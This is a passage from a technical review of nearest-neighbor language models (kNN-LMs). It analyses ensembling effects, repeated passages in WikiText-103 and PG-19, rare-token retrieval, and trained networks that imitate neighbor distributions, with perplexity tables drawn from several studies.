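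Models that share part of their training disagree less. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo trained groups of models from a common starting point in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) and found that disagreement shrank predictably as the models branched off later. An output matrix retrained on top of a frozen network is an extreme case of late branching. Mixing Xu and colleagues' output-state matrix with the base model improved on the matrix alone by only 0.23 points, compared with 2.63 for the independently trained model.

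The neighbor term helps almost as much as a model from an independent training run, even though the frozen base network computes all its keys and queries. That shared network should make the neighbor term disagree very little with the base model, so the useful disagreement must come from the stored examples or from the choice of hidden state.

### Neighbors in larger ensembles

If the neighbor term helped only by acting as a second model, another language model should be able to replace it. Xu and colleagues compared ensembles of $K$ language models with ensembles of $K-1$ language models plus the neighbor term, for $K$ up to four. Two language models did slightly better than one plus the neighbor term, with perplexities of 18.941 and 19.174. But three language models plus the neighbor term had what Xu and colleagues call a considerable edge over four language models.

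Diminishing returns probably explain part of this reversal. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the loss that could still be removed by adding models to an ensemble of $K$ fell roughly as $1/K$. Going from one model to two therefore removes half of the loss that could be removed at $K=1$, while going from three to four removes only a twelfth of it. If Xu and colleagues' models behaved similarly, the fourth language model reduced the loss about a sixth as much as the second did, so the neighbor term had a much smaller improvement to beat.

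A fourth training run adds little to an ensemble because most of the random disagreement between members has already averaged out. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a model's avoidable loss into a part that averaging removes and a part that remains because all the members make the same errors. A component that still helps noticeably in a larger ensemble is probably correcting some of these shared errors. Four members are too few to be sure, since some random disagreement remains. The evidence that nearest neighbors correct shared errors would be much stronger if they still helped an ensemble of twenty or more models.

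Comparing ensembles by their number of predictors favors the nearest-neighbor model because it ignores storage. The datastore takes up 293 gigabytes, while a language model with 268 million parameters needs about half a gigabyte at the same precision. However, adding the neighbor term doesn't require a new training run.

### Whether the gain is "just ensembling"

Xu and colleagues list ensembling two models among their "probably wrong hypotheses". But the first of their three main causes, combining predictions from the attention-side state and the output state, is also a form of ensembling. They credit it with 55% of the gain.

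The two statements are consistent as worded. Xu and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the gain comes *purely* from combining different models, but they call it unsurprising that a kNN-LM benefits from averaging. They attribute only about half of the gain to combining two states within a single model.

The evidence for the two statements is less consistent. The 55% figure comes from mixing a small trained output matrix with the base model, which recovers about that share of the improvement. Measured the same way, a second random seed recovers 109%. Xu and colleagues rightly don't conclude that random seeds explain the whole gain, because two changes can lower perplexity by the same amount for different reasons. They checked this for the second seed by testing larger ensembles, but reported no such check for the output matrix.

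Mixing the base model with both the trained attention-side matrix and the datastore would test whether the matrix and the datastore help in different ways. Replacing the matrix with the datastore lowers perplexity by 1.26 points. If adding the datastore while keeping the matrix lowered it by only about the same amount, the matrix would contribute nothing that the datastore lacks. If perplexity fell by much more, the two would help in partly different ways, and the 55% figure would overstate how much of the kNN-LM's gain comes from combining the two states.

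### A sparse copy of the base model

The neighbor distribution is sparse. It gives most words zero probability, so mixing it in moves probability from many unlikely words to a few likely ones. This shift alone is not enough to improve perplexity. Xu and colleagues mixed in copies of the base model's own predictions, cut down to between 32 and 1,024 of the most likely words, and found no improvement at any temperature they tried.

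The condition on $\bar r$ explains why. A model is fully calibrated if, among all the contexts in which it makes a particular prediction, each word follows with exactly the predicted frequency. For such a model, any sparser or sharper copy of its own distribution has an average ratio of exactly 1, by the same sum as before, so mixing in the copy can't help. Real language models come close to full calibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to recalibrate 45 public models and improved their log-loss on new text by less than 0.34%.

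So this control was likely to fail even if sparsity is useful when combined with something else. It does show that the second predictor must contain something not already in the base model's output.

In a second version, Xu and colleagues kept the base model's probabilities for words that appeared among the retrieved neighbors and set all others to zero, ignoring the neighbors' distances. They tried this with and without removing duplicates, and the best result lowered perplexity by 0.5 points. They compare this with a drop of nearly 2 points for the kNN-LM, although their main results give 2.58.

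The list of retrieved words therefore accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the gain by itself. The base model's own top words could not provide as much, so the search finds useful candidates. But most of the gain depends on how the neighbor distribution divides probability among those candidates.

### Training an output layer on the mixed loss

Xu and colleagues had trained their extra output matrices to predict well alone, even though only the mixture's perplexity mattered. They therefore tried training one on the mixture's loss directly:

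$$L = -\ln\big(\lambda\, p_{new}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{LM}(y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct next word and $p_{new}$ is the new matrix's prediction. They set $\lambda$ to 0.25 and trained only the new matrix. This should mainly improve the new matrix's predictions for words that the base model predicts badly. But the result was no better than the base model alone, with either hidden state and with either one or three vectors per token.

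Ordinary training had already found useful matrices, so the problem here must lie in the training procedure or in how well its results carry over to new text.

The gradient suggests one possible problem. Compared with ordinary training, the mixed loss multiplies each token's correction to the new matrix by

$$\frac{\lambda\, p_{new}(y)}{\lambda\, p_{new}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{LM}(y)}$$

which is the new matrix's share of the mixed probability. If the matrix starts out random, it gives each of the 33,000 tokens a probability of roughly 1/33,000. For a word to which the base model gives 0.1, the correction is then about one ten-thousandth of its usual size. Even for a hard word with a base probability of 0.001, it is only about one hundredth. The new matrix would learn very slowly at first, though some optimizers rescale small gradients and would make up for part of this.

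Another possible problem is that the base model had already trained on the same text. The words it still gets wrong there may not resemble the ones it gets wrong in new articles, so a matrix trained to correct its errors on the training text may not help with new articles.

Training predictors on the loss of their average has generally worked poorly. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared it with independent training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Five small networks classified 68.1% of the images correctly when trained independently, but only 62.7% when trained on their joint loss. The jointly trained networks' predictions shifted in opposite directions and the shifts canceled out in the average. This made the networks look diverse without making them useful on new data. The same effect can't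 have fully occurred in Xu and colleagues' work, because their base model was frozen and couldn't shift in response.

### What the oracle score measures

The oracle perplexity uses whichever predictor gives the correct word the higher probability, which amounts to choosing $\lambda = 0$ or $\lambda = 1$ for each word after seeing the answer. No other $\lambda$ can do better on any word, because a weighted average never exceeds the larger of the two probabilities. The oracle perplexity is therefore the best that any rule for setting $\lambda$ could reach.

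The perplexity is 14.230 for the datastore with squared distances and 14.980 for the second language model. The table shows these scores as nats gained over the base model.

| Second predictor | Gain with fixed $\lambda$ | Gain with oracle | Share achieved with fixed $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datastore | 0.126 | 0.424 | 30% |
| Second language model | 0.138 | 0.373 | 37% |
| Matrix trained on the attention-side state | 0.066 | 0.249 | 27% |

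The datastore could improve on the base model more than the second language model could, but a fixed $\lambda$ captures less of that potential improvement. On words that the base model gets wrong, the datastore's successes are larger or more frequent than the second model's, but so are its failures. In this sense, the errors of the base model and the datastore are complementary.

However, the oracle score exaggerates how complementary two predictors are, because it counts a predictor's successes and ignores its failures. For example, a predictor could give "the" a probability of 1 in every context. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and the base model gives it a probability of 0.4 each time it occurs, the oracle perplexity falls from 21.75 to about 20.8. Yet this predictor's output doesn't depend on the context, and mixing it into a well-calibrated model would not help at all.

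How much of the oracle's gain is achievable depends on how reliably the better predictor can be identified in advance. He et al. trained a small network to predict whether the neighbors would give the right word at least as high a probability as the base model. Its inputs were the base model's hidden state and confidence, along with statistics about the preceding words, but not the retrieved neighbors. Using it to choose which searches to skip worked no better than skipping them at random, which He et al. attributed partly to noisy yes-or-no labels. A network trained to set $\lambda$ directly worked better, and could skip half of the searches with almost no increase in perplexity.

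*You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* instead sets $\lambda$ according to how similar the closest retrieved passage is to the current context. It sorts contexts into 32 groups by this similarity and tunes a separate $\lambda$ for each group on held-out text. In Khandelwal and colleagues' system, this lowered test perplexity from 16.12 to 15.50, increasing the original gain in nats by about 27%. A cruder measure of similarity, based on shared words instead of hidden states, worked nearly as well, at 15.54. Similarity therefore gives some indication of when to trust the retrieved passages.

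## Which predictions improve

Retrieving from a datastore makes most words slightly harder to predict. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) found that retrieval lowered the probability of 58% of tokens in Wikipedia text and raised the probability of the other 42%. The fall in perplexity therefore comes from a minority of predictions. Khandelwal and colleagues thought that retrieval helps most with rare patterns, such as rare names and facts. Later measurements support this for passages that closely resemble something in the datastore, but not for rare words as such.

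### Three versions of the long-tail explanation

Khandelwal and colleagues reported that the examples on which their system helped most usually contained rare patterns, such as facts, names and sentences that nearly repeat the training text. This could mean at least three things:

- The neighbors help when the context is unusual, whatever word comes next.
- The neighbors help to predict words that rarely occur in the stored text.
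- The neighbors help when the datastore contains nearly the same passage.

Unusual contexts, rare words, hard predictions and repeated passages often occur separately. An unusual sentence can continue with a common word. A rare surname can be easy to predict in an article that has already used it ten times. A passage that appears in two Wikipedia articles may contain no rare words.

Xu and colleagues also use "long tail", but they mean the thousands of unlikely words in a single predicted distribution, not rare words or passages.

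### What the hand-picked examples show

Khandelwal and colleagues picked their five published examples by hand from cases in which the neighbors did much better than the base model:

| Next word | What the closest stored passage has in common with the test passage |
|---|---|
| honour | Two nearly identical sentences about the Gallipoli campaign |
| development | The same rugby team, and the words "impact on the" |
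| 1998 | The same concert tour by the band U2 |
| Carmen | An opera by the same composer, Bizet |
| develops | A similar description of a different mushroom |

Apart from "Carmen", the next words in the examples are fairly ordinary. The unusual part is the passage before them, or the presence of something so similar in the datastore. The examples therefore fit the first and third versions of the explanation better than the second.

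Examples chosen for their large improvements can show that a kind of success occurs and how, but not how common it is or whether rare patterns benefit more than other text, because nobody counted the rare patterns on which the neighbors did badly. This selection also favors words that the base model predicts poorly, since only those leave room for a large improvement, whatever its cause.

Names and similar patterns often appear as rare sequences of words, which a simpler kind of memory might also capture. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by mixing the base model with an n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting what followed the last few words in the training text. This lowered validation perplexity by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

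The Gallipoli example suggests why. The test passage ends "as well as Turkey, to", and the stored passage ends "and indeed in Turkey, to". The exact match at the end is only "Turkey, to", which is little help in predicting the next word, but the passages share dozens of words just before these endings. An n-gram model can't use this earlier match, but a hidden state computed from the whole passage can. Near-repeated passages could therefore still help a lot, even though n-grams did poorly.

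Another of their experiments added a continuous cache, which stores hidden states from earlier in the test document and so makes it easier to reuse a rare word, such as a name the article has already mentioned. The cache lowered test perplexity only from 18.65 to 18.27 without the datastore, and from 16.12 to 15.79 with it. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that transformers can already copy recent words through attention. If so, a rare name is hard to predict mainly the first time it appears.

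### Passages repeated from the stored text

Most of the gain on WikiText-103 disappears when the datastore excludes passages that share eight or more consecutive tokens with the test text. Drozdov and colleagues tested this in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* by removing a 200-token window around each match.

They also ran it on PG-19, a collection of books, where they expected much less repetition. They trained a new base model of the same design on 2,000 volumes, or about 150 million tokens. The last column below gives the share of the gain that remains after the removal, with perplexities converted to nats.

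| Test text | Base model | Full datastore | Overlaps removed | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 | 22% |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 | 84% |

With the full datastore, the gains are almost equal: 0.146 nats per token on WikiText-103 and 0.148 on books. Without the overlaps, they are 0.033 and 0.125. Repetition therefore accounts for most of the gain on WikiText-103, but a datastore can help just as much on text where long repeated sequences contribute little.

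The books contain many stock phrases, which may explain part of this. A life of Napoleon from 1896 describes theaters as "thronged from pit to gallery". The closest stored passage has a theater "crowded from pit to dome", which gives the wrong word, but the sixth neighbor has "from stall to gallery". In a passage by Thoreau about floating down a historic stream, the word "stream" comes from the 42nd neighbor. In both cases the closest match is only loosely similar, and a search that returned a single neighbor would have missed the right word.

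The figures for WikiText-103 are approximate because the removal was crude. A 200-token window includes text that isn't repeated but covers the same subject, and some of that text might have been useful. A copied passage with a small change every few words could also stay in the datastore. Drozdov and colleagues didn't report how much text they removed.

Setting λ by the similarity of the closest passage improved test perplexity on WikiText-103 by 0.62 points with the full datastore, but by only 0.02 with the overlaps removed. On this benchmark, then, the rule seems to work mostly by recognizing repeated text. On the books, it lowered perplexity slightly in both cases, from 43.93 to 43.58 with the full datastore and from 44.97 to 44.78 without the overlaps.

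They also tried the rule with just one neighbor per prediction. These are the results on the WikiText-103 validation text:

| Neighbors | How λ is set | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 17.96 |
| 1 | fixed | 17.10 |
| 1 | by similarity of hidden states | 16.63 |
| 1 | by shared words | 16.38 |
| 1,024 | fixed | 16.06 |

A system that retrieves one passage and weights it by the words it shares with the current context obtains 83% of the gain that Khandelwal and colleagues got from 1,024 neighbors. This rule's scores are slightly inflated because Drozdov and colleagues tuned the weights on the same text they used for scoring. With so few neighbors, shared words are also a better basis for weighting a passage than the hidden states used to retrieve it. One would expect both results if much of the WikiText-103 gain came from copying the continuation of a repeated passage.

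### Which kinds of words benefit

Drozdov and colleagues grouped the words of the validation text by part of speech and found that the datastore improved predictions for every group. The six groups with the highest base-model perplexity benefited most: adjectives, adverbs, nouns, numbers, proper nouns and verbs. If the neighbors mainly supplied facts, names and numbers should instead account for most of the improvement. The base model's perplexity on adjectives was 105.37, and the datastore lowered it by 16.3%, compared with 10.6% for the text as a whole. In the books, adjectives benefited much less.

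Retrieval can lower average perplexity while making most individual predictions worse. Wang and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on WikiText-103, with a datastore built from the same training text. Retrieval lowered its validation perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They then sampled 5,000 passages from the validation and test text and compared the probabilities of the actual next tokens with and without the datastore. Retrieval raised the probability of fewer than half the tokens in every part of speech, and of less than 40% of adjectives, verbs and pronouns.

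The two studies used different base models, but their results for adjectives are easy to reconcile because a few large improvements can outweigh many small declines.

Because losses are limited, we can also estimate how much the successful 42% of tokens gain. If the sampled passages improved by the same average amount as the validation text, 0.161 nats per token, the successful tokens would have to gain an average of 0.38 nats each if the other 58% lost nothing, and 0.78 nats if the others all lost the maximum of 0.29 nats. The geometric mean of the successful tokens' probabilities would therefore rise by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.2.

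Wang and colleagues offered the 58% as one reason why a kNN-LM doesn't write better text than its base model. The figure is less informative about perplexity because it counts every loss equally, regardless of size. If the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.95 and the neighbors give it 0.94, that token counts as a loss, though the effect on perplexity is negligible. The figure also doesn't show whether the tokens predicted better are rare or common.

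### Rare tokens

In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida and colleagues directly examined rare next words. Their base model was GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), and their datastore held the WikiText-103 training text. They chose the number of neighbors (1,024) and the temperature (10) that gave the lowest validation perplexity.

They thought the standard test text contained too few rare tokens, so they made a new test set. From the original training text, they picked the documents with the highest share of one- to four-token sequences that occur nowhere else in it. They divided these documents into new validation and test sets and used the rest of the training text for the datastore. The table gives their results on both the standard and new test sets, with the gain in nats and the shares of rare tokens calculated from their figures.

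| Test text | Base model | kNN-LM | Gain in nats | Tokens with under 1,000 stored occurrences | Tokens with under 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.37 | 10.74 | 0.291 | 8% | 56% |
| New | 17.30 | 15.68 | 0.098 | 13% | 56% |

The gain on the new test text is only a third as large. The additional rare tokens are too few to explain the difference, though Nishida and colleagues suggested that they limit the benefit of retrieval. The share of tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences rises by about five percentage points. Even if each of these extra tokens had the largest possible loss instead of an average gain, the overall gain would fall by less than 0.03 nats, but it fell by 0.19.

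A better explanation is that the selection removed repeated passages. A document full of sequences that occur nowhere else shares little text with other documents. Nishida and colleagues make this connection when they compare their result with that of Drozdov and colleagues. The new test set therefore adds evidence that near-repeated text is important.

The main analysis grouped the tokens of the new test text by how often each occurs in the datastore, then compared the average probability that the neighbors gave the correct token with the base model's average. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences, the neighbors' average was lower, and the difference was largest below about 1,000. For more common tokens, the neighbors' average was similar or higher. Changing the number of neighbors or the temperature didn't help the rare tokens, and smaller GPT-2 models gave consistent results.

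Four of their examples show the pattern. The hit rate is the share of predictions for which the correct token appears among the 1,024 neighbors.

| Token | Occurrences in datastore | Neighbors' probability | Base model's probability | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

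### Why the search misses rare tokens

Low hit rates lower the neighbors' average because every miss counts as zero. With 1,024 neighbors, the hit rate was close to 100% for tokens with at least 100,000 occurrences and fell below 50% for those with fewer than ten. With 16 neighbors, it was below 50% for tokens with fewer than 10,000 occurrences.

Retrieving more neighbors makes it more likely that the correct token is among them, but it also brings in more competing tokens. At a very high temperature, a token with only five stored occurrences can receive at most about 0.5% of the neighbor distribution (5/1,024), even if the search finds all five. This would help explain why the rare tokens did even worse at higher temperatures. The best temperature for the text as a whole may be a poor choice for rare tokens.

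Nishida and colleagues looked in the datastore for the causes of the misses and found three differences between rare and common tokens, though each has limits as an explanation.

To compare how scattered the keys are for rare and common tokens, Nishida and colleagues computed the center of each token's keys and the distance from every key to that center. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The ratio was higher for rare tokens, which means that their distances varied more relative to the mean. This doesn't establish that rare tokens' keys are further apart, because doubling every distance would leave the ratio unchanged.

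Nishida and colleagues also found that a stored key's nearest neighbor was less likely to have the same next token when that token was rare. For tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, the nearest neighbor usually had a different one. This is partly unavoidable, because a token that occurs once in the datastore has no other key, so its nearest neighbor must belong to another token. These mismatches make retrieval harder for rare tokens, but they may result simply from having few examples.

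The third difference is that the compressed copies of the keys were less accurate for rare tokens, probably because FAISS fits its compression lists to a sample made up mostly of common tokens. The neighbors also tended to do worse than the base model where compression errors were large, but the relationship was weak. Across tokens, the correlation between the average compression error and the neighbors' average advantage was −0.20, so a linear relationship would account for about 4% of the variation. Token frequency could also affect both quantities without either causing the other.

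### Why the averages don't settle the question

Nishida and colleagues conclude that a kNN-LM doesn't improve predictions of rare tokens and mainly improves those of common ones. Their measurements don't support so strong a conclusion, because they compared average probabilities, while perplexity depends on the average log probability.

Suppose an article mentions a rare name four times. The base model gives it a probability of 0.001 at the first mention and 0.6 at each later one. The neighbors give it 0.8 at the first mention, because a similar passage is stored, and 0 at each later one.

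| | First mention | Each later mention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Neighbors | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The mixture gains 5.30 nats on the first mention and loses 0.29 on each of the others, an average gain of 1.11 nats per mention. Average probability, however, makes the neighbors look much worse than the base model and makes mixing them in seem harmful. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two kinds of average but expect the trends to be similar. The trends may differ for rare words, because the base model's probabilities for these words can vary most from one mention to the next.

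The FreeBSD example suggests that this matters in practice. The test passage begins with "FreeBSD", and the model has to predict it again a little later. The base model can copy the word from the context, which explains how it gives such a rare token an average probability of 0.32. A datastore with six occurrences of the word can add little. It is most likely to help at the first mention, but an average over all mentions hides any effect there.

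Nishida and colleagues also state that the neighbors beat the base model on a smaller share of predictions as tokens get rarer. This share doesn't depend on averaging probabilities, so it is better evidence that the neighbors succeed less often on rare tokens. But like the split between 42% and 58%, it doesn't measure the size of each gain or loss.

They further suggest that low-frequency tokens make up most of the 58% that Wang and colleagues found. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as low. Tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences make up only 8% of the original test text, so they can't be most of the 58%. Tokens with fewer than 100,000 occurrences are numerous enough, but they make up more than half of all text and include words as ordinary as "song", on which the neighbors did better than the base model.

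The choice of base model also limits what the study shows about the same-text gain. GPT-2's developers excluded Wikipedia from its training data, so Nishida and colleagues used a new-text datastore. Some of the benefit for common tokens may come from learning Wikipedia's style and formatting, which a model trained on WikiText-103 would already know. They chose the new-text setting because kNN-LMs are known to be most effective in it, and left the same-text case to future work.

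Finally, a rare token is not the same as a rare fact or name. GPT-2's tokens include pieces of words, so an unusual surname may consist of several common tokens. The answer to a factual question can also be a common token, as with the U2 tour that ended in 1998. "Intoxicated" and "recommendation" are rare in the datastore but ordinary English words. Nishida and colleagues describe both examples as related to factual knowledge, but their "intoxicated" passage is about bees in a laboratory, and "recommendation" refers to advice on sleep in the previous sentence.

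### Rare words in the context

Nishida and colleagues also briefly tested whether retrieval helps more in rare contexts. They grouped predictions by how often the last one to five tokens of the context appear in the datastore, and found that the neighbors' probabilities followed much the same trend as the base model's. Retrieval therefore gave no special advantage after rare sequences. But the frequency of a few tokens is a poor measure of whether the datastore contains a useful passage. "Impact on the" is a common sequence, yet retrieval worked well after it because a stored passage discussed the same rugby team.

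Liu and Kim's experiments in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* suggest a different conclusion. They gave two models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often each model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They grouped the pairs by the average frequency of their content words. The models were GPT2-XL and a small GPT-2 trained on 50 million words of mainly child-directed speech.

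Retrieval helped mostly when the words were rare. The small model's accuracy rose by an average of 14 percentage points on sentences with rare words and didn't change significantly on those with common words. GPT2-XL improved from 41% to 70% on relative clauses with rare words, and from 89% to 95% on those with common words. Sentences with common words had less room for improvement, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

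This doesn't contradict the finding about rare next tokens. The two sentences in a pair are almost the same, so the comparison depends mainly on the grammatical difference between them and little on the rare words. The neighbors may help the model apply a familiar pattern when the words are unfamiliar. In line with this, retrieval worked better when the retrieved examples contained the same grammatical structure. The most similar examples without that structure never did better than randomly chosen examples with it. Liu and Kim note that they tested only three kinds of English construction, and accuracy on such pairs is a different measure from perplexity.

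### The version that survives

The third version of the long-tail explanation has the best support. On WikiText-103, removing datastore passages that share long sequences with the test text eliminates most of the same-text gain, and one well-matched neighbor provides most of the benefit of 1,024. In the books, a similar phrase or construction can be enough even without a long shared sequence. The datastore helps when it contains a passage whose continuation also fits the current one. There may be only one or two such passages, even when the word that follows is common.

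The evidence so far shows that retrieval often fails to find rare next words, but not that their log-loss gets worse. A direct test would use a same-text datastore, group whole words and names by frequency, and measure the change in log-loss separately for the first mention in each article. A second run without near-repeated passages would show whether any benefit for rare words goes beyond copying.

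## Whether trained weights can replace the stored examples

Memorization alone barely lowers perplexity, although a network that had memorized the training text might be expected to help if retrieval works by finding a passage whose continuation fits the current text. Networks that take the datastore's keys as input, or learn to imitate the neighbor distribution, do much better, but they also add parameters and training, which can lower perplexity by themselves.

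### Networks that memorize the training text

Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second copy of their base model without dropout. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which makes exact memorization harder. The new model's training loss fell to zero, meaning it gave nearly every training token a probability close to 1, so a transformer of this size can memorize all 103 million training tokens. Mixing this memorizing model with the base model improved validation perplexity by only 0.1 points, while mixing in the datastore improved it by 1.9.

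Xu and colleagues obtained an even smaller effect by averaging the base model with a deliberately overfitted one. Perplexity fell from 21.750 to 21.732, less than 1% of the datastore's gain. A normally trained second model lowered it by 2.809 points, so memorizing the text removed nearly all the usual benefit of averaging two models, probably because an overfitted model is often confident and wrong on new text.

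These results count against memorization in the weights as an explanation, but a datastore does more than record what followed each context. It also has a measure of which contexts are alike. Zero training loss guarantees only that a network has memorized what followed each context. The network can do that by learning to tell "Warbrick had a lasting impact on the" apart from every other context in the training text, which doesn't help it recognize a similar sentence in a new article. The kNN-LM also keeps an exact record, but it compares contexts using hidden states from a model that was trained with dropout and did learn to predict new text.

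So memorization combined with a good similarity function could still explain the gain. Building a datastore from the memorizing model's own hidden states could test this. If that datastore helps much less than the usual one, the memorizing model probably failed because of its similarity function.

### A network trained on the datastore's keys

Chiang and colleagues gave a small network the base model's hidden states as input, so it didn't have to learn its own way of representing contexts. They trained it on the pairs in the datastore, with each key as input and the stored next token as the correct answer. The network computes

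$$\text{scores} = W\big(z + \text{LN}(\text{MLP}(z))\big)$$

where $z$ is the key, MLP is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of 4,096 numbers, LN is layer normalization and $W$ is an output matrix. They made two passes over the WikiText-103 pairs and then mixed the network's predictions with the base model's.

| System | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20.13 |
| Base model and network trained on keys | 18.68 |
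| Base model and datastore | 16.92 |

The network obtains 1.45 of the datastore's 3.21 points, or 45% of the gain (43% in nats), and takes up less than 4% of the storage. (On a small synthetic dataset, the same kind of network did better than the datastore.)

This network has the same structure as the base model's last feed-forward layer and output matrix, and it learned from the same text. It is therefore close to a second copy of those layers, trained after the layers below had stopped changing. Chiang and colleagues give no perplexity for the network alone, so it is unclear whether it predicts better than the original final layers or only makes different errors.

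The extra feed-forward layer doesn't seem to have helped much. The network improved its base model by 0.075 nats, compared with 0.066 for the single output matrix that Xu and colleagues trained on the attention-side state. The network matched a smaller share of the datastore's gain than the matrix did only because the datastore helped more in the network's system, by 0.174 nats compared with 0.126.

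Two passes over the text are also far too few to memorize it. The network probably learned general patterns linking hidden states to next words and retained little of individual passages. The remaining 55% of the gain could come from individual passages, but a larger network or longer training might also capture some of it.

### Soft labels

Ordinary training treats the word that came next as the only correct answer. If a training sentence continues "impact on the game", training lowers the probability of "development" in that context, even though it would have been a reasonable continuation. Yang et al. (2022) suggested that this overcorrection explains why nearest neighbors help. To address it, they trained on soft labels, which divide the probability among several words, and took these labels partly from the neighbors.

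Xu and colleagues objected that if the labels helped because they were soft, they wouldn't have to come from neighbors. They trained a new model of the same design on soft labels from the base model's own predictions, but it did not reproduce the kNN-LM's gain.

The test shows that soft labels aren't enough by themselves. But a model trained to copy the base model has little to add to it, just as a sparse copy of the base model's predictions added nothing. The test therefore doesn't settle whether soft labels made from *neighbors* can teach a network something useful.

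### How a network learns to imitate neighbors

*MLP Memory* and *Memory Decoder*, two 2025 papers that share several authors, describe networks that learn from neighbor distributions. For every context in the training text, the researchers searched the datastore in advance and saved the resulting distribution as the training target. They left out each context's own entry, because including it would have made the target almost the same as the ordinary label.

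Leaving it out turns the target into a prediction of the next word from the *rest* of the training text, which is also what a datastore provides for a new article.

Both networks combine this target with the ordinary one:

$$L = \alpha\,\text{KL}\big[p_{kNN}\,\|\,p_{net}\big] + (1-\alpha)\big(-\ln p_{net}(w)\big)$$

Here $p_{net}$ is the network's prediction, $w$ is the actual next word, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. *MLP Memory* uses $\alpha = 0.4$ and *Memory Decoder* uses $\alpha = 0.5$.

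Written out, the loss is the same as training on a single soft label, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the network:

$$q(y) = \alpha\, p_{kNN}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[y = w]$$

Suppose the actual next word is "game", and the other stored passages give 0.6 to "development", 0.3 to "game" and 0.1 to "district". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the label is 0.65 for "game", 0.30 for "development" and 0.05 for "district". Imitation training therefore uses soft labels that contain information from similar passages.

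*Memory Decoder* reports that four other losses worked less well, including a symmetric version of the divergence and an explicit penalty on words to which the neighbors give no probability. Its explanation is doubtful. It states that the chosen divergence heavily penalizes probability on those words, but they contribute nothing to the sum. The loss directly penalizes too little probability on words that the neighbors support. Probability on other words matters only because it leaves less for the supported ones.

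### MLP Memory

The network in *MLP Memory* is a stack of feed-forward layers without attention. Its input is a hidden state from the base model, which already combines information from the whole context. The network works best with a state from about 70% of the way up the base model, such as layer 25 of 36 in GPT2-large. A datastore usually works best with a state from the last block, so the best key for a lookup is not necessarily the best input for a trained network.

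Adding the network to GPT2-large lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 15.81 to 11.41 with 8 layers (221 million parameters) and to 11.25 with 36 layers (772 million). More than tripling the network's parameters reduced perplexity only slightly further.

These figures don't measure the same-text gain, because the new network had learned from WikiText-103 and GPT-2 had not. When the researchers continued training GPT2-large itself on WikiText-103 in the ordinary way, its perplexity fell to 10.43, lower than with any of the added networks. Adding a datastore lowered it further, to 9.43. This second drop is a same-text gain, because the model had already trained on the stored text.

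In a separate experiment, *MLP Memory* compares the two approaches at equal training compute and fits a curve of perplexity against total size for each. The combined system's curve has a 17.5% larger exponent on WikiText-103 and a 24.1% larger one on a collection of reviews, news and Wikipedia text. A larger exponent means that perplexity falls faster as size grows, but not necessarily that it is lower. The table shows the perplexities that the published curves give at the combined system's three sizes. It assumes that size is measured in billions of parameters, because that is the unit that gives plausible values.

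| Total parameters | WikiText-103, ordinary training | WikiText-103, with imitation network | Mixed collection, ordinary training | Mixed collection, with imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 248 million | 12.4 | 12.7 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 710 million | 10.6 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 9.6 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

At equal size and compute, the imitation network is slightly worse in small systems and slightly better in the largest. The differences at 1.5 billion parameters are only 2% to 3%, and each curve for the combined system is fitted to only three sizes. The exponents imply that the advantage might grow in larger systems, but these results alone are weak evidence that it would.

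The most direct test of imitation in *MLP Memory* varies $\alpha$, the weight on imitation, from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$, the network has the same input and structure but trains only on the actual next words. Both extremes did worse than 0.4, so imitation helped. How much it helped is unclear, because the published plot rescales the perplexities so that the best is 0% and the worst is 100%. *MLP Memory* attributes the poor results at high $\alpha$ to overfitting on the next-word objective, but its formula gives that objective less weight as $\alpha$ rises.

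The network spreads its probability over fewer words than the base model does, but over more than the neighbors do. Across 20,000 test contexts, 99% of the probability went to an average of 617 words for the base model, 308 for the network and 126 for the neighbors. The neighbor distributions gave non-zero probability to an average of 251 words, but more than 0.1 to only about two. *Memory Decoder* reports "two or three" words, which may therefore better describe the number with substantial probability than the number with any probability at all.

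### Memory Decoder and its controls

The network in *Memory Decoder* is a complete small transformer that reads the text directly, so it can be added to any base model with the same vocabulary. For the main version, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT2-small model on WikiText-103 and then trained it to imitate neighbor distributions computed with a fine-tuned GPT2-xl. They mixed this one 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2 models of four sizes.

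| System | GPT2-small | GPT2-medium | GPT2-large | GPT2-xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.89 | 18.29 | 15.80 | 14.39 |
| With a datastore | 15.62 | 12.95 | 12.21 | 11.30 |
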